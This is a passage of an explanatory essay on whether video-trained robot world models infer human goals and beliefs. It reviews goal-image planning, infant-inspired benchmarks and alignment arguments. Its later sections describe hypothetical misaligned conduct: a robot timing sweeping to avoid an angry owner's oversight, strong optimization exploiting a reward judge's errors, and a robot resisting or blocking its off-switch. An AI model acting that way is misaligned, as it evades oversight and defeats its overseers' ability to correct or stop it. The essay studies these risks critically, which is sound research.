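This is impressive for a system that had never seen the rooms and had no reward for any of the tasks, but it needed some help. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. For the last two tasks, they supplied three photographs in sequence: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished result.

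Its successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. These models need less help than their predecessor and plan toward a single image of the final state. Success on a real arm rose with model size. In tasks that involved moving objects, only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping. With smaller models, the arm often dropped the object.

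### Why a photograph is a literal specification

A goal image doesn't fully avoid the trouble with written goals, even though nobody has to define "empty table" in words. The planner treats the image as a very detailed definition of the goal, so every patch counts toward the distance, whether or not the owner cares about it.

V-JEPA 2 divides each frame into 256 patches. Suppose the owner photographed the bare table on a sunny afternoon, and the robot starts work after the curtains are closed. The change in light adds 0.1 to the distance in every patch, for a total of 25.6. A cup left on the table covers 4 patches and adds 2 in each, for a total of 8. The light makes no difference to an arm bolted to the table, because it adds the same 25.6 to every plan. But a robot that can walk across the room could reduce the distance three times as much by opening the curtains as by removing the cup.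 Irrelevant details in a goal image therefore become a bigger problem as robots gain the ability to change more of them.

Old photographs cause a similar problem. If a newspaper was on the table when the owner took the picture, a table without one counts as unfinished.

The distance to a goal image doesn't count damage outside the frame, such as cups broken on the floor, and the image doesn't specify how the robot should reach the final state. V-JEPA 2's intermediate photographs partly specified this, because they required the robot to hold the object on the way. A single final image, as in RoboJEPA, is more convenient and lets the planner choose from more paths, including bad shortcuts.

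Better features could reduce the weight of things like light, but they may also drop things that matter. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) took a smaller model that solved a standard task with one large block 98% of the time and trained it on scenes with several small objects. It succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. The objects moved so little that ignoring them barely hurt the model's predictions, so the encoder stopped representing them. The distance to the goal image was then nearly the same for every plan. Adding an inverse dynamics model during training forced the features to retain enough information to recover each action, and success rose from 0.3% to 35%. This method protects information about what the robot's actions visibly change. But a pen stroke on a half-written letter is smaller than any of those objects,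 and a robot that never writes would have no action from which to learn about it.

Strohm and colleagues also compared photographs with sentences as ways to specify a goal. On tasks that involved only moving to a colored zone, the robot succeeded 84% of the time with a goal sentence and 100% with a goal image. For pushing objects, a single sentence rarely worked, but a series of sentences describing the stages did about as well as one image. Photographs were therefore at least as good as sentences for showing this robot where things go. But a sentence such as "push the purple object to the blue zone" leaves out details that aren't part of the goal, such as the light and the newspaper.

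### How much text the newest robots use

Robots that learn from human video improved quickly in 2026, but most of them also learned from text. *XPACE* (2026) describes a humanoid trained on 5,000 hours of human and robot video. It stacked bowls in 15 of 20 trials, although none of its robot demonstrations showed bowl stacking. It had learned the skill from recordings of people that included their hand and wrist movements. Adding human data to the robot data raised its success rate at putting a banana in a basket from 50% to 80%. Captions accompanied the training videos throughout, and a language model wrote alternative versions of the instructions.

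*EgoScale* (2026) trained dexterous robot hands on video from cameras that people wore, with detailed tracking of their hands, and performance kept improving as the amount of video grew. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) extended this approach to 50,000 hours and found that each doubling of the data raised success in simulation by a similar amount. Both use hand movements as labels, so their video does not entirely lack actions.

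| System | Main video | Source of actions | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours from the internet | Under 62 hours of robot recordings | None for planning |
| RoboJEPA | About 15,000 hours of robots | Robot recordings | None for planning |
| XPACE | 5,000 hours of people and robots | Human motion labels and robot recordings | Captions and instructions |
| EgoScale | Human video from worn cameras | Hand tracking and some robot data | Instructions |
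| Open-HumanWAM | 50,000 hours from worn cameras | Hand-motion labels | Descriptions of the videos |

*A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists language among the training data for about half of the robot world models in its table. The systems that plan without text show that a robot can learn physics and control from video, but their goals come from photographs that a person chose. One version of Open-HumanWAM also takes a visual goal, although its training videos come with descriptions.

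These robots therefore give only partial support to the second premise of the hopeful argument, that a learner can extract purposes from perception alone. They have learned to bring about a result someone shows them, and the tests rarely measure anything beyond that result. In one of XPACE's tasks, the robot had to pour water out of a bottle, and a trial counted as a success once the robot had lifted the bottle and tilted it past 45 degrees, regardless of where the water went.

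## Whether models that predict video represent intentions

Suppose someone reaches every evening for a half-written letter on the right side of a table, with a cup on the left. A model that predicts video could learn that the hand goes to the right, or that it goes to the letter. Both rules predict the recordings equally well, but only the rule about the letter relates to what the person wants. As in Woodward's test with infants, we can tell which rule the model has learned by switching the positions of the letter and the cup and checking where the model predicts the hand will go.

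For a robot's purposes, a model represents an intention if some internal state stands for what the person is after, stays the same when the layout changes, and affects the model's predictions. Accurate predictions of ordinary evenings can't show that a model has such a state, because habits and goals mostly lead to the same behavior on those evenings. The second premise of the hopeful argument requires a learner to acquire such states from perception alone.

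Researchers look for representations of intentions in these models with violation-of-expectation tests, using the model's prediction error in place of an infant's looking time. They also use pairs of scenes that differ only in what someone wants or knows. If the model predicts the same behavior in both, its prediction does not depend on the mental state.

### Predicting the next second in a kitchen

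V-JEPA 2, the Meta model that planned robot movements to reach a goal shown in a photograph, is also good at anticipating what people will do. It was tested on predicting the action that would begin one second later in Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of cooking videos from cameras that people wore. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged across action types, well ahead of earlier systems.

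The model learned its features without labels, but the researchers trained the readout, a small network that turns the features into guesses, on verb and noun labels such as "wash" and "cup". Numeric codes would have worked as well as words. The labels add human judgments about where one action ends and the next begins, and which differences between actions matter.

One second before an action starts, the hand is often already moving toward the tap, so much of the answer can be predicted from movement alone. "Wash cup" is also the right answer whether the person is clearing up for dinner or about to make more tea. The result therefore shows that the features contain a lot of information about the next act, but not whether they contain the reason for it.

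Accidents are more revealing, as in the experiments with children and apes. For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2020), Epstein, Chen and Vondrick collected about 20,000 clips of people slipping, dropping things and crashing. Annotators marked when each action stopped going as intended, and networks learned to recognize that moment, but did much worse than people. A network first trained to guess the playback speed of videos performed competitively with one first trained on a large set of labeled actions.

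A video's playback speed is unrelated to the goals of the people in it. Falls are sudden and jerky, so a network can probably recognize many accidents without knowing what the person was trying to do. Putting a letter in the wrong envelope is also an accident, but it looks the same as putting it in the right one.

### A test for babies and machines

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests models on cases where predicting from an agent's habits gives a different answer from predicting from its goal. The silent animations show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode starts with eight clips in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by either an expected or an unexpected ending. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier clips, so a model that goes by appearances will misjudge which ending is unexpected.

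The benchmark asks five questions.

| Question | What changes at the end | What should be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent want a particular object? | The two objects swap places | It goes to the old place, where the other object now is |
| Does the preference belong to that agent? | A new agent may appear | The familiar agent chooses the other object |
| Can obstacles change its choice? | A wall may enclose the preferred object | It chooses the other object when both are within reach |
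| Are some actions only a means? | The barrier that it used a key to remove is gone or out of the way | It still fetches the key |
| Does it move efficiently? | The obstacle on its route disappears or moves | It still makes the old detour |

Before the test, a network can train on 28,000 background episodes, which contain only expected endings and show separately what the network must combine in the test. For example, some show an agent choosing between two objects right beside it, and others show an agent crossing the grid to a single object, but none show an agent crossing the grid to choose between two. The network's score is the percentage of pairs in which its prediction error is lower for the expected ending, so guessing gives 50%.

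In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed some of these animations to 58 infants aged 11 months over video calls. They compared the infants with three neural networks. One of these, the Video RNN, predicted the next frame from the frames before it.

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer, a network that compares the parts of each frame that have changed with those in earlier clips. It took only video as input but learned to predict both the next frame and the agent's recorded position. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained a transformer to predict only the next frame.

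Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) present IRENE, a network that receives each object's type, shape, color and position instead of pixels, in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) went further and built a planner and a theory of agents into their model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

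The infants' results are looking times, so the table shows only whether they looked longer at the unexpected ending. The other columns are percentages. Efficiency appears twice because one task tests what the observer expects of an agent that has moved inefficiently from the start.

| Task | Infants looked longer | Video RNN | Video transformer | Next-frame transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
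| Particular object | Yes | 47.6 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Agent's own preference | No clear difference | 50.3 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Obstacles | No clear difference | 74.0 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Means to an end | No clear difference | 79.9 | 92.6 | 58.9 | 71.5 | 98.5 |
| Efficient agent | Yes | 99.5 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 96.0 |
| Inefficient agent | No clear difference | 50.1 | 29.5 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 96.6 |

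(The scores are not perfectly comparable. Hein and Diepold averaged the prediction error over the whole ending, for instance, while the tests of the Video RNN and IRENE used the frame with the largest error.)

### How to read the scores

The infants' four null results don't mean that infants lack these abilities. In the new-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the ending meant to be unsurprising, and its novelty may have held the infants' attention. The key used in another task was an unfamiliar tool, and infants have done better in other experiments with tools they knew. So for most of the benchmark, the "infant" answer comes from earlier research rather than from these infants.

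Like the infants, the early networks predicted that an efficient agent would keep moving efficiently, but they did badly on the task about whether an agent wants a particular object. The Video RNN was at chance on that task because it predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object. A behavioral cloning network scored 26.3%, well below the 50% expected by chance, which means it had consistently learned the place instead of the object. Across all six tasks, Stojnić and colleagues found that an imaginary observer who is never surprised would resemble the infants more closely than any of the three networks did.

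Efficient movement seems easy to learn from video, since every network scored above 90% on it. But a network can learn that shapes take short routes without representing their goals. The video transformer's 82.1% on the task about a particular object is more encouraging. The next-frame transformer's 73.7% is lower but in some ways more impressive, since that network had no information about which shape was the agent or where it was.

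To see how their model did this, Hein and Diepold removed small parts of the earlier clips one at a time. The predictions depended most on the agent's first or last steps, which include the moment when it reaches an object. A single earlier clip worked about as well as all eight. They also trained simple readouts on the network's internal activity, and these recovered the positions of the agent, the goal, the key and the lock. The network therefore encodes where the goal object is, but it is harder to say whether the network represents that object as something the agent wants, because a readout shows only that information is present.

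Both transformers performed at chance on the task with a new agent, which is a reason to doubt that they represent intentions. What they had learned about the preferred object was not tied to the agent that preferred it. They may have learned something closer to "shapes end up at the blue object" than "this agent wants the blue object". In 28% of cases, the video transformer's predicted frame showed the familiar agent where the video contained a new one. A household robot with the same weakness might learn that letters end up on the desk without learning that one person in the household cares about them and another throws them away.

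A low score can also mean that a model responds as infants do. The video transformer scored only 29.5% on the inefficient agent because its internal activity hardly differed between agents that had moved efficiently and those that had not, and it predicted efficient movement from both, much as the infants seem to have done.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The video transformer's predicted frames suggest that it had not learned what the key was for, despite its score of 92.6% on means to an end. In 47% of cases, it predicted that the agent's first step would take it at least partly to the key's position, even though the key was usually far away. In the background episodes, the key had always been right next to the agent. The model also often predicted that the green barrier would vanish toward the end of the clip although nobody had used the key, because in training the barrier had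 always disappeared by then.

Li and colleagues found a similar mistake in their next-frame transformer, which scored only 21.4% when a barrier actually blocked the goal. The model predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. It had probably learned to associate fading with the number of frames elapsed, and the agent had farther to walk in the test. TimeRewarder, which treats elapsed time as progress toward a goal, has the same weakness.

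A shortcut can also make a worse model score higher. Predicting that the agent will walk straight to the goal is correct when the barrier is absent or out of the way, so a network that ignores barriers does well on two of the three versions of this task. IRENE did best among the learned models when the barrier mattered, at 83.5%, but scored 52.4% when the barrier was present but irrelevant. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute such lower scores to IRENE relying less on the shortcut. However, a model that predicts the agent will fetch a key it doesn't need has also failed to learn what keys are for.

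IRENE's results depended heavily on how the researchers described the scene. When they gave it only the relations between neighboring objects, its score on the agent's own preference rose to 98.2%, but its score on one of the efficiency tests fell from 98.1% to 31.7% because it could no longer take distant obstacles into account.

### When the concepts are supplied

The Bayesian model nearly solved the benchmark. It extends the inverse planning used for the dots in a maze. It gives each agent lasting preferences and a lasting efficiency, the β in the Boltzmann formula, and estimates both across clips.

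Suppose the model's prior is equivalent to one earlier visit to each of two objects, blue and red. After eight clips in which the agent goes to the blue object, the estimated probability that it will choose blue again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. If the agent then walks to the red object, which is now where the blue one was, the probability that red is its goal rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. This change of about 0.9 registers as a large surprise. If the agent instead walks to the blue object in its new place, the change is only about 0.1. A new agent starts at 0.5 for each object, so neither choice is very surprising. When a wall encloses the blue object, the model removes that object from the list of possible goals and rescales the remaining probabilities.

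Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine this with measures of surprise about efficiency and about individual movements. An observer who already has the concepts of an agent, a preference and a plan can evidently answer all five questions from eight short clips. The learned networks had the same clips and 28,000 episodes of practice, so their shortcoming was in how they interpreted the clips.

The model also needed direct access to the objects and their positions, although a variant that inferred these from three-dimensional scenes performed similarly. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with the model, partly because it converts surprise into a judgment using classifiers trained on synthetic episodes similar to the test. This objection to the comparison is fair, but tuning those classifiers can't explain how the model keeps one agent's preferences separate from another's.

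A smaller amount of built-in knowledge can also help. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) trained networks on sequences of pictures in which living actors followed a preferred object to its new place, while inanimate ones repeated their old path. With 320 training examples, a network that received a mark on the living actors predicted every test case correctly, compared with about 80% for a network without the mark.

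In a further experiment, the networks could observe whether an actor moved on its own. A network that learned to recognize this first, and then learned to predict where actors go, was nearly perfect, while one that had to learn everything at once reached only 85%, even with the largest dataset. A learner without language could acquire this concept, since noticing that something moves by itself requires no text. But the researchers knew in advance that this concept was the useful one and taught it first.

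They also gave a version of Woodward's reaching test to 200 adults and eight models trained on both images and language. In half of the videos, a living actor, such as a girl or a dog, went to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocked something inanimate, such as a ball, toward one of them. The two objects then swapped places, and the observer chose what would happen next. The table shows the percentage of answers in which living actors went to the same object as before and inanimate things took the same path as before.

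| Observer | Living actor | Inanimate object |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |

Either column can mislead on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the adults on inanimate objects, but it mostly predicted the old path for living actors too. Qwen 3.5 Plus distinguished living actors from inanimate objects at least as well as people did. The eight models recognized whether an actor was living in 98% of cases on average, so those that failed could identify living actors but didn't use that distinction in their predictions. Newer models may well do better, but all of them learn from text, so their results tell us little about what video alone can teach.

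### Where someone thinks the object is

The benchmark doesn't test beliefs, because its agents can see everything. Li and colleagues added tests of belief. In eight clips, a clover-shaped agent always looks for a heart-shaped object in the same room. A second agent then moves the object to another room. In the true-belief version, the clover sees this happen. In the false-belief version, it is away at the time, so it should look in the original room when it returns.

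The next-frame transformer scored 97.5% on the true-belief version but only 2.4% on the false-belief version. It almost always predicted that the clover would go where the object really was, so its high score on the true-belief version does not show understanding. The deaf homesigners in Nicaragua also predicted that a newcomer would act on facts the newcomer could not have known.

Li and colleagues caution that the model may not have learned that walls block an agent's view. Prediction error can also understate what a model has learned. In their tests of helping and hindering, where the model scored around 60%, it sometimes predicted that an agent would approach the right companion but drew it arriving from the wrong side, which increased its error on the correct ending. Poor drawing is a less plausible explanation for paired scores that sum to almost 100%, however, such as 97.5% and 2.4%.

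Training on prediction does little to reward learning about false beliefs. If people at home look in the wrong place once in every 200 times they fetch something, a model that ignores beliefs and always predicts that they go to the object's real location will be right 99.5% of the time. Tracking what each person has seen would be hard to learn and would improve only the remaining 0.5% of predictions. Footage with many mistaken searches would reward it more, but someone would have to recognize the need for such footage and collect it.

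A simulator can produce such cases on demand. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network that takes in the behavior of simulated agents in a grid. One part encodes an agent's character from its past episodes, another encodes its present state of mind from the current episode, and a third uses both codes to predict what the agent will do. In some episodes, the simulator moved objects while an agent couldn't see them, and ToMnet learned to predict that the agent would act on its outdated belief.

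This is evidence that a network can learn to take beliefs into account by observing behavior, without any text. But Gandhi and colleagues point out that the training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how general the learned ability was. The Video RNN and the behavioral cloning networks that failed on Gandhi and colleagues' benchmark took their basic design from ToMnet.

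*Structured Machine Theory of Mind* (2026) uses labels for beliefs and desires, which also come from a simulator. A simulator can provide them because its programmers wrote the code for the agents' beliefs and desires. Nobody can extract the same labels from a recording of a kitchen. An annotator could guess what the owner believes about the letter, but the system would then learn from the annotator's theory of mind rather than working one out from the footage.

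### Asking video generators to act out a belief

Video generators can show a person doing almost anything, so researchers can test whether the generators show what a person with a particular belief would do. In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 generators a starting image and a sentence that described someone's state of mind but never specified an action. If the image shows a letter on the desk and the prompt says that its owner believes it is still on the table, the video should show the owner going to the table.

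The benchmark has 744 prompts for 372 images. The prompts come in pairs that share an image and differ only in what the person perceives, believes or wants. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos, and on a sample of 100, its judgments about intentions matched those of the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time.

| Generator | Visual quality (1 to 5) | Common sense (1 to 5) | Intention accuracy |
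|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 59.5% |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 47.2% |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 39.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 23.0% |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11.9% |

Video models can apparently learn to depict people convincingly without learning why people act. Of the 11 models, Veo 3.1 showed the intended action most often, although its visual quality tied for the lowest. LTX 2.3 had the lowest intention accuracy but nearly the best rating for physical and everyday common sense.

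Li and colleagues report an "Omniscient Bias", a tendency of video models to show people acting on the true state of the scene instead of on what they believe, but don't give a separate rate for it. The scores could also have other causes. A video in which the person does nothing relevant counts as a failure too, so intention accuracy can fall far below 50% without any confusion about beliefs. Veo 3.1 scored 58.3% on prompts about beliefs and 61.6% on prompts about desires. If ignoring beliefs were its main problem, the gap would probably be larger.

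The generators also had to keep the scene consistent. For example, a video could correctly show someone opening an empty box that they believe contains a cup, but then show a cup inside, which would make the false belief true. The best generator on this measure kept the scene consistent in 68.3% of videos.

These tests have limited relevance to learning without language, because every prompt is a sentence. When a generator succeeds, the knowledge may come from the part that processes text. When it fails, it may have misinterpreted the sentence or been unable to turn a described mental state into movement. A household robot needs to do the reverse and infer mental states from movement. A model could do that well and still be unable to generate video of someone acting on a belief described in text. The results do show that training on enormous amounts of realistic video, supplemented by text,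 does not reliably produce an understanding of beliefs.

### What a child's camera records

The Zero-shot World Model (2026) comes closer to the conditions of the hopeful argument. It was trained on 868 hours of video from cameras worn on children's heads. If a young child is awake for 12 hours a day, that is about ten weeks of experience, far less than the million hours of internet video used to train V-JEPA 2. But it was tested on physical understanding, such as how objects move, and not on what the people in the footage want or believe.

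A model needs physical understanding to infer goals. If it doesn't know that walls are solid, it can't tell that someone is walking around one, and the next-frame transformer may have failed the false-belief test because it didn't understand what walls hide. Physical understanding isn't enough, though, because the cup falls in the same way whether someone dropped it or threw it.

Researchers could give models trained on such footage the same tests that infants get. They could film Woodward's reaching test and compare a model's prediction errors for the two possible reaches, with no labels or prompts at any stage. To test whether the model represents beliefs, they could film one person leaving a letter on a table and another moving it to a desk, varying only whether the letter's owner is in the room during the move.

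## Knowing what people want and acting on it

Suppose a future model passes both of those tests. It predicts that the owner will look for the letter on the table after somebody has moved it to the desk, and it represents the letter as something the owner means to finish. We still wouldn't know whether a robot that uses the model would keep the letter dry. The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that the system acts on what it has understood, but a system can correctly predict what somebody wants without having a motive to help them get it.

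### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The best-known version of this objection comes from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who said that the genie knows what people want but doesn't care. In passages that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger argues that it would not help to instruct the machine to replace its first goal once it is clever enough to understand what people really meant. A programmer has to write this instruction before the machine is clever, so the code will contain some rough stand-in for "what people really meant". The machine will keep pursuing the stand-in even after it has learned how the two differ.

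Barnett points out that such a genie isn't disobedient, because it cares about exactly the goal in its code and not about what the programmer intended. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this to natural selection. People learned that sex is pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they kept using contraception.

In the original table example, the robot earned 95 points for sweeping and 40 for careful carrying. Understanding the owner perfectly would not change either score, and it could make the robot more harmful. If an angry owner would interrupt the work, a robot that predicts anger well will wait to sweep until the owner is out.

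### Watching Ahmed in a queue

Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed version of the objection in *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay about future systems that learn mainly by reinforcement. The essay first explains why today's language models seem so different from those systems. When the next letter of a pretraining text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context. The model therefore learns to do what it observes people doing, and it picks up human desires and habits because they shaped that behavior.

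Byrnes credits this process with about 99% of what language models can do. In a partly invented example, an untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and further training raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases.

A reinforcement learner has no such direct route from watching to doing. Suppose it watches Ahmed stand in a queue. It learns something about his goals and beliefs, and it learns that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. None of this makes it want to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream. In Byrnes's terms, everything it observes is an "is" rather than an "ought", including facts about what other people think and feel. A learner can understand people without wanting to help them, as hunters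 and soldiers understand those they are about to kill.

The learner's wants have to come from its reward function, which a programmer writes in code. People have something similar in their brains, which makes food rewarding when they are hungry and pain bad. Most people also have social drives, so they are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does, and less likely if someone they despise does. Because nearly everyone has these drives, we easily assume that anybody who understands others will care about them at least a little. Byrnes guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

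The argument seems right to me. A robot that has watched its owner for years may know that a soaked letter upsets the owner, just as it knows that water soaks paper, but neither fact determines its goals. The forecast that the most capable future systems will learn this way is much less certain. But a robot that learns without text resembles Byrnes's reinforcement learner more than it resembles a language model, so the argument applies to it even if the forecast is wrong.

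### Putting something that understands into the reward

One reply is that programmers no longer have to define human values in code, because the code can query a model that understands them. Barnett distinguishes a function that anyone can query from a machine that understands values but might lie about them or stay silent. A reward function could call a model like GPT-4 to rate how good an outcome is, which largely answers Bensinger's complaint that programmers can offer only a rough stand-in for human values.

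In the comments on Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky answered that getting human values into a machine's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences. Another commenter noted that a program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. That takes very little code too, and nobody thinks it would make a machine safe. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a built-in model could evaluate every decision using all the information the system has. They are right that this makes the model far more useful, but it only provides advice, and the system still has to seek good verdicts honestly.

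Developers can also use a judge's score as the reward. The judge might be a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behavior, or a language model that scores behavior against written principles. Byrnes accepts that this works for current language models, where the judge only nudges the system toward some of the behaviors it learned in pretraining, and a penalty keeps it from drifting far. A system that learns all its behavior from reward needs much stronger optimization, which finds the cases that the judge gets wrong. A language model optimized that strongly ends up printing the same word over and over, which is harmless. A system that plans well could instead carry out a competent plan for something nobody wanted. The robot that moved the spoon behind the patient's head was a small, clumsy example of this.

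A better judge postpones this problem for as long as it can keep up with the system it judges. But the judge of a robot without language would also have to learn from behavior alone, so it would have all the same difficulties inferring purposes and limits from video.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith finds some hope in the fact that language models learn what concepts like helpfulness and honesty mean very early in their development. He grants that a system can know these concepts without being motivated by them. But if a system understands honesty before it can do much else, training can at least reward honesty rather than a crude early substitute.

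It is also hard to show that a language model lacks motives. One of Barnett's commenters asked what anyone knows about how these models work inside that would justify saying they only predict human preferences. Byrnes doesn't think current models are secretly hostile, but he warns that training which rewards success by any means may gradually replace what they learned from people.

### Whether imitating video would help

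A model trained to predict video also learns to produce the kind of thing it observes, but it produces pictures rather than actions. After watching people carry cups, it can draw a hand carrying a cup. Latent actions, inverse dynamics models and hand tracking can supply the missing actions. A policy cloned from footage with these labels would probably share part of the language model's advantage. It would carry cups because people do, and it would respect many limits that no programmer had thought to list.

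A policy cloned from household footage would have a narrower advantage than a language model, because text also contains reasons, regrets and discussions of things that never happened, which the footage lacks. For example, someone who has only read about forged letters knows that most people would object to one.

The policy also needs a way to choose whom to imitate, because videos show owners, burglars and toddlers handling cups very differently. Developers train language models further to bring out a helpful character, and could do the same for a robot by training it on demonstrations from careful people.

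However, many robots that learn from video don't imitate anyone. V-JEPA 2 uses footage only to learn how scenes change, so the people in its training videos play the same role for it as Ahmed does for the reinforcement learner. TimeRewarder turns videos into a reward, and the robot finds its own way to earn it. Even a cloned policy could lose its careful habits if programmers later used reinforcement learning to make it faster. The more a robot's skill comes from such training, the more the contents of its reward function matter.

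### Treating the written reward as a clue

Programmers can also change how the machine uses the reward they write. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as its definition. The paper compares this to conversation. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. A robot should likewise interpret a reward in light of the situations its designer had in mind.

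Suppose w\* is the true reward and w̃ is the one the designer wrote. The method assumes that

P(w̃|w\*) ∝ exp(β·E[w\*·φ(ξ)]).

Here ξ is the path that a robot following w̃ would take in the designer's test environment, φ(ξ) is the path's feature totals, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. The designer is therefore likely to write a reward that produces behavior there that is good under the true reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

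Suppose the programmer of the table-clearing robot has added the penalty for broken cups and tested the robot only on tables without paper. The true reward for wetting a letter might be 0, −100 or +100, each with a prior probability of one third. All three would have led to the same behavior in the tests, so the written reward doesn't favor any of them. The table shows the value of the robot's two best options in each case.

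| Way of clearing the table | Wet letter: 0 | Wet letter: −100 | Wet letter: +100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump the cups and the letter in the sink | 70 | −30 | 170 | 70 | −30 |
| Carry the cups to the sink and the letter to the desk | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A robot that maximizes the average over possible rewards still dumps the letter in the sink, because averaging removes the uncertainty. Uncertainty about the reward affects the robot's actions only if it plans for the worst case.

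Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world where the designer knew about grass, dirt and a target, but forgot that there might be lava. A robot that followed the reward exactly as written often went through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design with cautious planning mostly avoided it. The method worked even when no feature identified lava and the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square. A household robot might leave a letter alone because it looks unlike anything in the tests, even if the robot doesn't know what letters are for.

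Both robots did considerably worse when a classifier first labeled every square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier mistook some of the lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. Inverse reward design had a harder calculation, because the written reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements. It had to find a weighted sum that would produce the same behavior, and also work out how far to trust it. A reward written in terms of cups, plates and trash could cause both problems at a table with a letter on it. The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine. They expect robots will need to ask the designer questions, and they warn that the method can't be expected to work if the possibilities it considers don't include the true reward.

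### Making an unknown goal the robot's own

An assistance game builds the questions in. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). It depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The assistant has to choose its actions from what has happened so far, and both try to maximize

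E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)].

An assistant in a game with Ahmed shares Ahmed's reward. Seeing Ahmed in a queue therefore gives the assistant evidence about what it should do, because it is evidence about what Ahmed wants.

Suppose sweeping the table gives the owner a benefit of 1 but also does harm of 100 if the letter matters. The robot can instead ask, perhaps by holding up the letter and waiting for a nod. Asking reduces the benefit by 0.2 but lets the robot clear the table safely. If the letter matters with probability p, sweeping without asking is worth 1 − 100p on average, and asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

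| Probability that the letter matters | Value of sweeping | Value of asking | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.8 | Asks |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.8 | Asks |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Sweeps |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Sweeps |

The robot asks whenever p is above 0.002, so even a small probability that letters matter is enough to protect this one. But if it has no hypothesis that letters matter, p is zero and it sweeps without asking, certain that it is helping.

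The same reasoning gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarizes the argument that if a robot is unsure what a person wants, the person's decision to switch it off is evidence, and preserving the switch serves the robot's own objective. Suppose p, the probability that the letter matters, is 0.001, and the robot has started to sweep when the owner lunges for the switch. If owners do this 90% of the time when a letter matters and 1% of the time when it doesn't, p rises to about 0.08. Sweeping is now worth about −7, so the robot should stop. If p starts at zero, nothing the owner does can raise it, so the robot has no reason to stop and may have a reason to block the switch.

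An assistance game therefore makes the fourth premise true by design, at least in theory, but the result still depends on the other three. The programmers still decide which values of θ are possible and what each one would lead a person to do. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows, a robot with the wrong assumptions about planning could conclude that the owner wants the letter soaked, and help soak it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the framework presents a moral choice as a technical one, because it treats facts about behavior as instructions for what a machine ought to do. It adds that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. Both objections are fair, though the first applies to any machine that learns its goals from people, and somebody has to make the moral choice.

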